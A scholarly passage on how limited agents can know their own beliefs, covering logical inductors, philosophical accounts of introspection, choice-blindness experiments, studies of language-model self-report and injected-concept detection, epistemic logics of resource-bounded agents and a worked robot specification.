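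Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use. On day n, it combines the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones, with a limit on how much each can lose. It then tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to no more than 1 over all days, so no trader can win without limit. Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders change gradually as prices change. But for each list of prices it tries, the algorithm has to consider every combination of truth values, and 50 sentences have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

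The algorithm therefore uses much more computation than any of the traders it guards against. It also cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about, which a reasoner short of time would need to do. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They leave open how quickly a faster inductor's prices could converge.

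## How agents might find out what they believe: accounts and experiments

A logical inductor ends up right about its own prices because a trader would otherwise profit from its mistakes. No similar mechanism keeps Zoe right about what she believes. If her neighbour asks whether she believes there is a hen in the yard, she answers at once and is usually correct, though she could not say how she does it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed three main accounts of how she does it. Each describes a procedure that ends in a belief of the form "I believe that p", and each predicts different mistakes.

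### Copying a stored belief

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, assume that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind in a particular way. They call this store the Belief Box, and they add a Desire Box for desires. (The boxes stand for the causal roles of beliefs and desires, not for places in the brain.) A monitoring mechanism then does three things:

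1. It copies a representation, p, from the Belief Box.
2. It puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___".
3. It places the result back in the Belief Box.

The mechanism requires no understanding of psychology, and Nichols and Stich say it would be trivial to build. It runs only when something activates it, so it does not produce an endless series of beliefs of the form "I believe that I believe". But copying cannot produce negative introspection, because if Zoe has no belief about the dog, the monitor has nothing to copy. She needs some further process to conclude that she has no such belief.

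Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and the monitor only detects. To explain her past behaviour or predict what she will do next, Zoe has to use the same general knowledge of how minds work that she uses to understand her neighbour. Because detection and reasoning use different mechanisms on this account, people should seldom be wrong about what they believe now, but should make the same kinds of mistakes about the causes of their own behaviour as about the causes of other people's.

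Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, objects that the monitor has to detect which box a representation came from. Zoe might suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is a dog. If the monitor copied that supposition into the wrong frame, she would conclude that she believed it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that beliefs have a characteristic pattern of neural activity, which an inner mechanism detects. Peters asks how the mechanism could have learned to connect that pattern with believing rather than supposing. This is a smaller problem for a robot, because its designer can keep beliefs and suppositions in separate files and give each file its own monitor. In a person, evolution or learning would have had to produce that arrangement.

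### Considering whether p

The second account turns the transparency that Evans described into a procedure. To find out whether she believes that p, a person asks whether p is true, and if she concludes that it is, she moves directly to "I believe that p". Alex Byrne is among the philosophers who defend this step.

Zoe can take this step only after concluding that there is a hen in the yard, and by then she believes it. The procedure therefore rarely gives a false result about what she believes when she finishes, even though the step looks poor as an inference, since a hen in the yard is no evidence that Zoe believes there is one. The procedure can be wrong about what she believed when she started, as it was for agent B. It can also miss a belief she already holds if her thinking does not lead her to it again. For example, someone who looks at the accident statistics may conclude that flying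 is safe and report that she believes so, even if an older, contrary belief still determines how she behaves on a plane.

Peters accepts that people often use this procedure but thinks its defenders have taken the step from p to "I believe that p" for granted. An opponent could say that Zoe hears herself think "there is a hen" in inner speech, and then interprets those words as a sign of what she believes. Peters responds with an account of how children learn the step. They discover that they can find out whether somebody believes p by asking her whether p is true. They then ask themselves the same question, and come to use the answer without interpreting anything.

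### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers holds that people have only one way to find out what anyone believes, themselves included. They infer it from the person's behaviour and circumstances. When a person does this for herself, she can also use her inner speech, mental images and feelings. She applies the generalisations that she uses for other people, such as that people usually believe what they assert, and concludes "I believe that p". She does this quickly and without noticing, so it seems to her that she simply knows.

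Nichols and Stich reject a cruder theory, on which people learn what they think only from their observable behaviour and their memories. They object that people can sit still and report in detail what they are thinking, so they cannot know it by watching their own behaviour. The objection does not apply to Carruthers's theory, because a person who is sitting still may have plenty of inner speech to interpret.

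If Carruthers is right, people should be wrong about their beliefs whenever their evidence about themselves is misleading, and should feel just as certain as when they are right. Kate, who accepted her therapist's mistaken view that she resents her mother, would be a typical case.

### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose a program keeps a log of its past answers, and someone asks it whether it believes q. To answer, it could copy from its store of beliefs, consider whether q is true, or read the log as a stranger would.

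| Situation | Copying | Considering whether q | Interpreting the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stores q and has always said yes to q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It stores only p and "if p then q", and has always said yes to q | No result | Yes, after deriving q | Yes |
| It stores q, but someone has changed the log to show that it said no | Yes | Yes | No |
| It stores q, but has just received strong evidence against q and has not yet revised its store | Yes | No | Yes |

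If the question is what the program explicitly believed when asked, copying never gives a wrong answer in these cases, though it gives no answer in the second. The other two procedures each go wrong twice. But copying works only if beliefs are stored as separate items that a mechanism can find, as in a knowledge base, and whether human beliefs are stored this way is an open question.

Psychologists have looked at whether children can report their own beliefs before they understand other people's. Nichols and Stich think the monitor is innate and works early, before children understand other minds well. If people instead learn their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, both abilities should appear together. In one common test, a child sees that a sweet box contains pencils and has to say what somebody who has not looked inside will think it contains. In another version, the child has to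 say what she herself thought before the box was opened. Three-year-olds tend to get both questions wrong. In 2001 Henry Wellman and two colleagues combined the results of 178 studies and found that performance on the two kinds of question improved with age in the same way.

Peters counts this against the monitor. But the question about the child herself is about a belief she gave up when she saw the pencils, so that belief is no longer in her Belief Box for a monitor to copy. The parallel shows that young children are bad at recognising false beliefs, including their own past ones, but they might still be good at reporting what they believe now.

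### Explaining one's own choices

The best-known evidence against introspection comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, the experimenters asked passers-by in a shopping centre to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings, supposedly for a consumer survey. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When asked why, people mentioned supposed qualities of the stockings, such as a better colour, and nobody mentioned their position.

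In an earlier experiment that Nichols and Stich describe, participants took a placebo after hearing that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. They then tolerated stronger electric shocks, but most denied that the pill had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People explain their own behaviour using theories about what usually causes such behaviour, and those theories can be wrong.

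Nichols and Stich accept this explanation, which fits their account. The shopper is right that she prefers the pair on the far right but wrong about why, so her mistake is in reasoning rather than detection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics who rely on the stockings study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A belief about the cause of one's choice is neither an introspective belief nor a self-prediction, so the study does not directly test either.

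The shopper in the study may still be mistaken about what she believed. If she says she chose the pair because she thought its colour was better, she implies that she thought so when she chose. She may have had this thought but not been influenced by it, or she may have made it up when the experimenter asked. Only in the second case would she be wrong about what she believed, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two cases.

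### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on whether people know what they chose. Participants saw pairs of photographs of faces and said which face was more attractive. The experimenters then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants often didn't notice the switch, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. One participant cited the woman's dark hair, and another cited her smile.

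These explanations resembled the ones people gave for their real choices in confidence, detail and emotional engagement. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that participants noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. Johansson, Lars Hall and others later found the same effect with jam. Most people did not notice when they tasted the jam they had just rejected, even when the two flavours were grapefruit and cinnamon-apple.

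Handing a person the wrong photograph is roughly like changing the program's log. She gets false evidence about her own past behaviour and accepts it. This supports the interpretive account of how people find out what they chose a moment ago. But it doesn't directly test how they find out what they believe, because their choice is a fact about the past and a preference for a face is not a belief.

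A later experiment by Hall, Johansson and a colleague, in 2012, came closer to testing belief. Participants rated how much they agreed with moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed with a statement now appeared to strongly agree with its opposite. They read out the altered opinions and asked participants to explain them.

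| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reversals of general moral principles that participants noticed at once | About one third |
| Further reversals of general principles that participants claimed afterwards to have noticed | 8% |
| Reversals on topical issues that participants noticed at once | Nearly one half |
| Participants who accepted at least one of the two reversals | 69% |
| Reversals that went unnoticed where the original rating was 1 or 9 | 31.3% |

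People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Politically active people noticed more often, but only when the statements were about topical issues.

Someone who agrees with a moral statement normally believes it, so this experiment bears on introspective belief. A participant who defends the reversed statement may still believe the original one and be wrong about her own opinion. Or she may have changed her mind, in which case she is right about what she believes now and wrong only about what she believed a few minutes earlier.

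Some later results favour the second reading. When participants saw the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one that the experimenters had falsely presented as their choice. In a 2018 study of political opinions by Thomas Strandberg and others, participants who had accepted a false record of their views still showed a shift towards it a week later. The shift was larger if they had given reasons for the new opinion than if they had only acknowledged it. People seem to infer from the record that they hold an opinion, find reasons for it, and so come to hold it, which would make the inference true even though the record was false.

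This reading weakens the case against introspection, but Carruthers's argument does not require the participants to be wrong about their present beliefs. He argues that they were interpreting themselves without noticing, so the feeling of knowing one's own mind directly is no evidence that one does. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he adds that his opponents have to accept two methods of self-knowledge, one for ordinary cases and one for these. He prefers a theory with one method because it is simpler.

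Peters replies that the experiments show at most that people often lack direct access to their attitudes. He seems right, because the experimenters asked about causes and past choices, where a person has little except interpretation to go on, and then supplied misleading evidence. Nobody has shown that Zoe interprets herself when she says she believes there is a hen. This would be hard to show, because we can find out what a person believes only through what she says and does.

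### Language models that predict their own behaviour

Researchers can record and change the internal states of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, while it answers a question. They can therefore compare its reports about itself with those states as well as with its behaviour, although many experiments still test only how well a model predicts its own behaviour.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information its behaviour did not reveal. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the first model could have made its predictions by running the same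 computation that produces the behaviour. Agent B could also predict its behaviour this way without having any belief about what it believes.

Later results on self-prediction conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, and each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were given a record of their own past behaviour, and their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their later behaviour. A different model given the same record reached 0.28. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by unrelated models, even when those models were stronger.

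### Language models that report an internal state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can report an internal state that the experimenter has put into it. He recorded the internal activity that a word such as "bread" produces in Anthropic's Claude models and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the word and then named the concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

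This experiment tests whether an agent can read one of its internal states, rather than testing self-prediction. But the state is not a belief, because an agent can have the concept of a hen active without believing that there is a hen.

How much the models can read of their own internal states is also unclear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable answers at the layer where detection was best, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Almost three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual but can't identify it, and then make up the rest, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues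 (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, however, found some information about which concept they had injected. They also raised another Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by first giving it a document arguing that such introspection is possible.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its internal activity was left unchanged. Models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials too, and could not reliably tell prompting from injection. A rule that reported an injection whenever the activity was unusually strong could pass Lindsey's test without introspecting. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that an injected pain state could change a model's behaviour while its reports of pain stayed almost level with those in control trials. The one exception was an excess of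 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error, which shows that the information was available to it.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing introspective belief. They gave models a question and a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" each showed up in the models' internal activity. After seeing labelled examples, the models classified the strength of each answer as one of three levels, and often did better than chance.

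Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier using only two names from each question, in the form they have before the network processes them. For Llama 3, one of the models, the classifier was right 50 per cent of the time about the true answer and 55 per cent about the false one, compared with 46 and 54 per cent for the model itself. The model's judgements may therefore have depended on the names, perhaps on how common they are, and not on its own state.

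A better test would change what a model believes but keep the question the same, so that the model could not infer the answer from the wording. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did something similar with preferences in 2025. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to features when making decisions, and the models then reported those weights accurately. But a model could have stored a description of its weights during training and repeated it when asked, without consulting the weights themselves.

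## Specifying an agent's internal states

A language model that repeats a stored description of its preferences can give the same answers as one that consults the preferences themselves. We need a definition of introspective belief to say which of them has one. In "the agent believes that it believes p", neither use of "believes" has a definite meaning for a limited agent until we specify how much reasoning the agent may do, when it must hold each belief, and what in the agent counts as holding it.

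A designer could avoid the problem by describing a program only through the values of its variables. Alechina and Logan explain in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that if one variable encodes "the agent believes p" and another encodes "the agent has the goal p", the designer can no longer state the general rule that no agent has as a goal something it already believes. But they hold that the program should determine which principles its beliefs obey. If it only looks up sentences in a database, its designer should not describe its beliefs as closed under logical consequence.

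### Specifying a knowledge base by its answers

Levesque's *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) describes a knowledge base by what one can ask it and tell it, regardless of how it stores the information. Its state is a set W of worlds. ASK returns yes to φ if φ is true at every world in W, and TELL removes the worlds where φ is false. A knowledge base that stores p and p → q therefore has the same state as one that stores p and q, because both leave the same worlds. Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine keeps the two operations but lets ASK be any computable function.

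Questions and messages can also mention what the knowledge base knows. Suppose Bolander's robot knows of exactly two blocks on the floor, the black one and the white one, and someone tells it "there is a block on the floor that you do not know to be there". Because "know" refers to the robot's state before the message, the robot can store "a block other than the black one and the white one is on the floor", which does not mention knowledge. Levesque proved that an ordinary first-order sentence can always record such a message.

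For an ideal agent, this kind of specification is complete, because its beliefs about the world fix all its beliefs about its beliefs.

A message about an unknown block on the floor can be ambiguous to a robot with limited reasoning. Suppose the robot's sentences also imply, through a long derivation it has not carried out, that the grey block is on the floor. On Levesque's definition the robot already knows this, so the message means that there is a block on the floor besides the black, white and grey ones. If the speaker counts as known only what the robot has worked out so far, the unknown block could be the grey one. The robot has to know which sense of "know" the speaker intended before it can store the right sentence. The definition of ASK sets no time limit, and in first-order logic no program can return all the answers it requires.

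### Programs that test for knowledge

A designer may want to give a robot an instruction such as "if you do not know where the striped block is, ask". *Modelling knowledge and action in distributed systems* (1989) defines an ordinary protocol as a function from an agent's local state, roughly the contents of its memory, to its actions. In a knowledge-based protocol, the actions may also depend explicitly on what the agent knows.

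Knowledge is defined from outside the agent. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every moment, in all possible histories of the system, when the agent's local state is the same as it is now. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes this as an external notion based on information. It satisfies every axiom of S5, so the agent has complete introspection without having to do anything.

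Such programs are circular, because what the agent knows depends on which histories are possible, which depends on what the program makes the agent do. Suppose a lamp is off and a robot has one chance to switch it on. Its program is "if you know that the lamp will stay off, switch it on". If the program makes the robot leave the lamp alone, the lamp stays off in every possible history, so the robot knows this and should switch it on. If the program makes the robot switch the lamp on, the robot does not know that the lamp will stay off and has no instruction to act, so no system fits the program. The program "if you know that the lamp will come on, switch it on" fits two systems, one in which the robot acts and one in which it does not. Similarly, the patient's premises about her treatment led to either no acceptable set of beliefs or two.

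Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, give a condition that guarantees exactly one system. The condition holds, for example, when an agent always knows the time and its tests concern only the past and present. One can then work out, moment by moment, what the agent knows and does.

But even a program with one system does not specify how a limited agent should carry out the program's tests. If the robot's memory contains p, p → m and m → q, it counts as knowing q immediately, so an instruction that begins "if you know q" applies before the robot has derived q. Alechina and Logan also give the example of a robot whose present local state occurs at only one moment of one possible history. This robot counts as knowing exactly what happens next, even if nothing in its memory is about the future.

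One remedy, called algorithmic knowledge, gives the agent a procedure for answering questions. The agent knows φ if the procedure returns yes when asked about φ, and a program can run this test. But as Alechina and Logan point out, the usual versions treat the procedure as instantaneous, so the designer still has to add the time it takes.

### Translating memory into beliefs

Alechina and Logan prefer to start from the machine's state, which consists of memory locations that each hold one of finitely many values. The designer supplies a fixed translation from these values to beliefs. For example, if the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees outside. An agent with two sensors may have contradictory beliefs, and one whose sensor has failed may have no belief about the temperature.

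These are all beliefs about the world. To give the agent an introspective belief, the designer could add a second location, which the program sets to 1 whenever it finds a reading in the first. The designer would then translate that 1 as "I have a belief about the temperature". Alternatively, the designer could translate the first location twice, once as a belief about the temperature and once as a belief about that belief. The formulas would be the same, but the introspective belief would then come only from the designer's choice, as it did for the thermostat.

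Other logics start from the sentences an agent has stored. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) uses these sentences, which may include beliefs about beliefs, to define the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) also uses them to compute what the agent is aware of, which the modeller had to supply separately in Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic.

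### Why behaviour is not enough

An observer without access to the agent's memory has to infer its beliefs from its behavior. If the robot fails to act on q, it may lack a premise, or it may have the premises but not enough time to derive q from them. If it does act on q, it may have already stored q or only just derived it, which was the difference between agents A and B.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a general method for inferring an agent's internal states. The observer treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Jago (2006), in *Belief and bounded rationality*, argues that this method greatly overestimates real agents' reasoning. For example, a student may believe that she should answer the questions in her logic exam and give the answers she thinks are true. A perfectly rational agent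 with those beliefs would get nearly everything right, so the method predicts that the student will too. Jago proposes that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent whose cognitive limits would prevent her from assenting to it.

Dennett had anticipated the worry. He recommends starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards, so that the agent is just "rational enough" to reach the conclusions that matter for its behaviour. Jago replies that nobody has a workable way to do this, and considers two candidates:

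- Hintikka's measure of logical competence counts how deeply the words "all" and "some" are nested in a sentence. An agent of competence d recognises every valid sentence with up to d nested layers. But it also recognises every truth of propositional logic, however long, and has the same competence in every subject. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem has not thought as hard about everything else.
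- One could instead remove the beliefs with the longest justifications first. This has the same problem with subjects, and the length of a justification may also be unclear. If an agent believes φ, ψ and φ → ψ, she may have inferred ψ from the other two, or inferred φ → ψ from ψ.

In Jago's account, an observer starts with what the agent's actions and statements show that she accepts, and adds what she can directly perceive. The observer then adds conclusions one inference at a time, stopping at the smallest number of steps, δ, that explains her behaviour. If she can see black clouds, thinks they mean rain and wants to stay dry, a few steps explain why she takes an umbrella, so the observer doesn't have to assume that she believes every logical truth.

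The best reply on Dennett's behalf is that exam results are also behaviour. If a student repeatedly fails to find long proofs, the observer has a reason to ascribe fewer beliefs to her, and can keep adjusting until the predictions work. Jago adjusts δ in much the same way, and concedes that anyone giving an account of this kind has to decide how rational to treat the agent as being. He also needs a measure of how relevant sentences are to one another, so that he does not credit an agent who has thought hard about quantum physics with equally well-developed beliefs about footwear. The reply shows that Dennett's method is usable, but Jago still seems right about the starting point. Before seeing any failures, an observer who starts by treating the student as ideally rational credits her with every theorem that follows from the axioms she accepts.

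Under Jago's definition, an agent believes φ if some line of reasoning with δ steps reaches φ. Oddly, if δ is 1 and she starts with p, p → q, r and r → s, she believes both q and s, although a single step would give her only one of them. The definition seems to describe what she could come to believe, and it includes no step by which she would find out that she believes it.

### Ascribing beliefs without knowing the strategy

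The order in which an agent reasons also causes problems when one limited agent ascribes beliefs to another. *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009) models agents with a knowledge base and a small working memory. At each step, an agent can read a sentence into memory, draw one inference, copy a sentence from another agent or do nothing. If the memory is full, a new sentence overwrites an old one.

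Suppose the second agent's memory has room for two sentences and contains p and p → q. The first agent knows this and concludes that the second will believe q at the next step. But the second agent may read r into memory instead, overwriting p. It may then read p again, overwriting r, and continue like this forever without deriving q. The first agent's inference is therefore wrong, even if it allows the second agent more time to derive q.

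Alechina and Logan proved that correct ascription cannot be guaranteed for agents with bounded computation and memory, even in the limit. They also proved that the first agent's ascriptions become correct in the limit if it knows the second agent's reasoning strategy. In the example, the first agent would only need to know that the second always draws an available inference before reading anything new.

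An agent that can search its own memory does not need to guess its own strategy. In the 2009 model, positive introspection is one of the actions. An agent with c in memory can use a step to add "I believe c", up to a limit on nested beliefs. Alechina and colleagues leave out negative introspection because the note "I do not believe c" would go out of date if the agent then derived c. Positive introspection can also go out of date, because the agent may later overwrite c and keep "I believe c". Recording the time of each note, as in step-logic, would avoid both errors.

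### A specification for a small robot

The following specification gives "the robot believes that it believes p" a definite meaning. Let p be "the dotted block is on the black block", m be "the black block is covered", and q be "the black block is stuck".

- **Language:** The robot's sentences are p, m, q, the conditionals between them, and reports of the form "at step t I believed φ" or "at step t I did not believe φ", where φ is p, m or q.
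- **Stored sentences:** At step 0, the robot's memory contains p, p → m and m → q.
- **Inference rules:** The robot has modus ponens. In one round it applies the rule wherever it can, and marks each new sentence with the number of the step.
- **Budget:** The robot has five steps. It uses the first two for rounds of inference, and each later step for one report about itself.
- **Access rule:** To report on φ, the robot looks for φ in its memory and reads the step marked on it. If that step is no later than t, it adds "at step t I believed φ". Otherwise it adds "at step t I did not believe φ".
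- **Time index:** The reports are about step 1.

The robot believes a sentence at a given step if the sentence is in its memory then. It keeps everything it derives. People ask it questions only after step 5, and it answers them by searching its memory.

The robot derives m at step 1 and q at step 2. At step 3 it checks p, which it has believed since step 0, and adds "at step 1 I believed p". This is a true belief about a belief, which is what we wanted to define. At step 4 the robot adds that it believed m, and at step 5 that it did not believe q. It has no beliefs about these reports, because its language has no sentences for them.

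Each row below changes one item and keeps the others. In every row, the robot says yes to p, m, q and the two stored conditionals, and has no answer to any other question about the blocks.

| Item changed | New version | Report on p | Report on m | Report on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Believed | Believed | Did not believe |
| Language | No sentences about belief | None | None | None |
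| Stored sentences | q as well | Believed | Believed | Believed |
| Inference rules | A further rule, from φ, φ → ψ and ψ → χ to χ | Believed | Believed | Believed |
| Budget | Three steps | Believed | None | None |
| Access rule | Reports "believed" if φ is in memory now, whatever its date | Believed | Believed | Believed |
| Time index | Step 0 | Believed | Did not believe | Did not believe |

Three of the changes make the robot report that it believed q at step 1. The report is true if the robot stored q from the start or if the further rule let it reach q in one round. It is false if the robot ignores the dates, because then it did not have q until step 2. So even if we had all the robot's answers about itself, we would not know whether they were right.

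### What a tester could find out

A tester who can interrupt the robot could tell these three cases apart by asking about q at steps 0 and 1. At step 0, only the robot that stored q says yes. At step 1, the robot with the further rule says yes too. The robot that ignores dates says no both times, which also shows that its later report is false.

A tester can also learn much about the robot's rules and inference budget by giving it new premises and seeing what it concludes. If the tester adds two more conditionals to the end of the chain, a robot with modus ponens and two rounds of inference will not reach the last sentence. The tester can run only finitely many tests, so they cannot exclude a rule that applies only in an untried case.

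Silence is harder to interpret. A robot may say nothing about whether it believed m because its language has no sentence for the report, because it ran out of steps, or because its access rule covers only p. If it gives a report when it has more time, it had run out of steps. If it stays silent however long it has, the tester has to look at the program to tell which of the other two reasons applies.

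The time index is easy to test here because the robot's reports contain dates. A robot that says only "I believe q" may be describing its memory at the time of the question or at the time of its answer. The tester can look for cases where the two differ, but only if the robot reasons slowly enough to be interrupted. Testing whether a sentence is stored has the same limit, because a robot that derives q before anyone can ask about it looks like one that had already stored q.

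*Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) combines two kinds of specification in a program that checks designs for groups of agents. For some agents, the designer describes only external behaviour over time, such as a requirement to answer every question within ten steps. For others, the designer specifies the order of the reasoning steps. Describing only external behaviour keeps the checking manageable and is enough if only the answers matter. But a specification of the robot's final answers about the blocks would fit every row of the table.

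The access rule most clearly requires inspection. If someone writes the three correct reports into the robot's memory in advance, it will answer exactly as the original does until a tester gives it new premises and asks what it believed about those. A more elaborate robot could pass that test too by running a separate model of its own reasoning to predict when each sentence will appear in memory. As long as the model is accurate, the robot's reports will match those of a robot that reads the dates. A tester can distinguish the two only by changing the date on m in the robot's memory and checking whether its report also changes.
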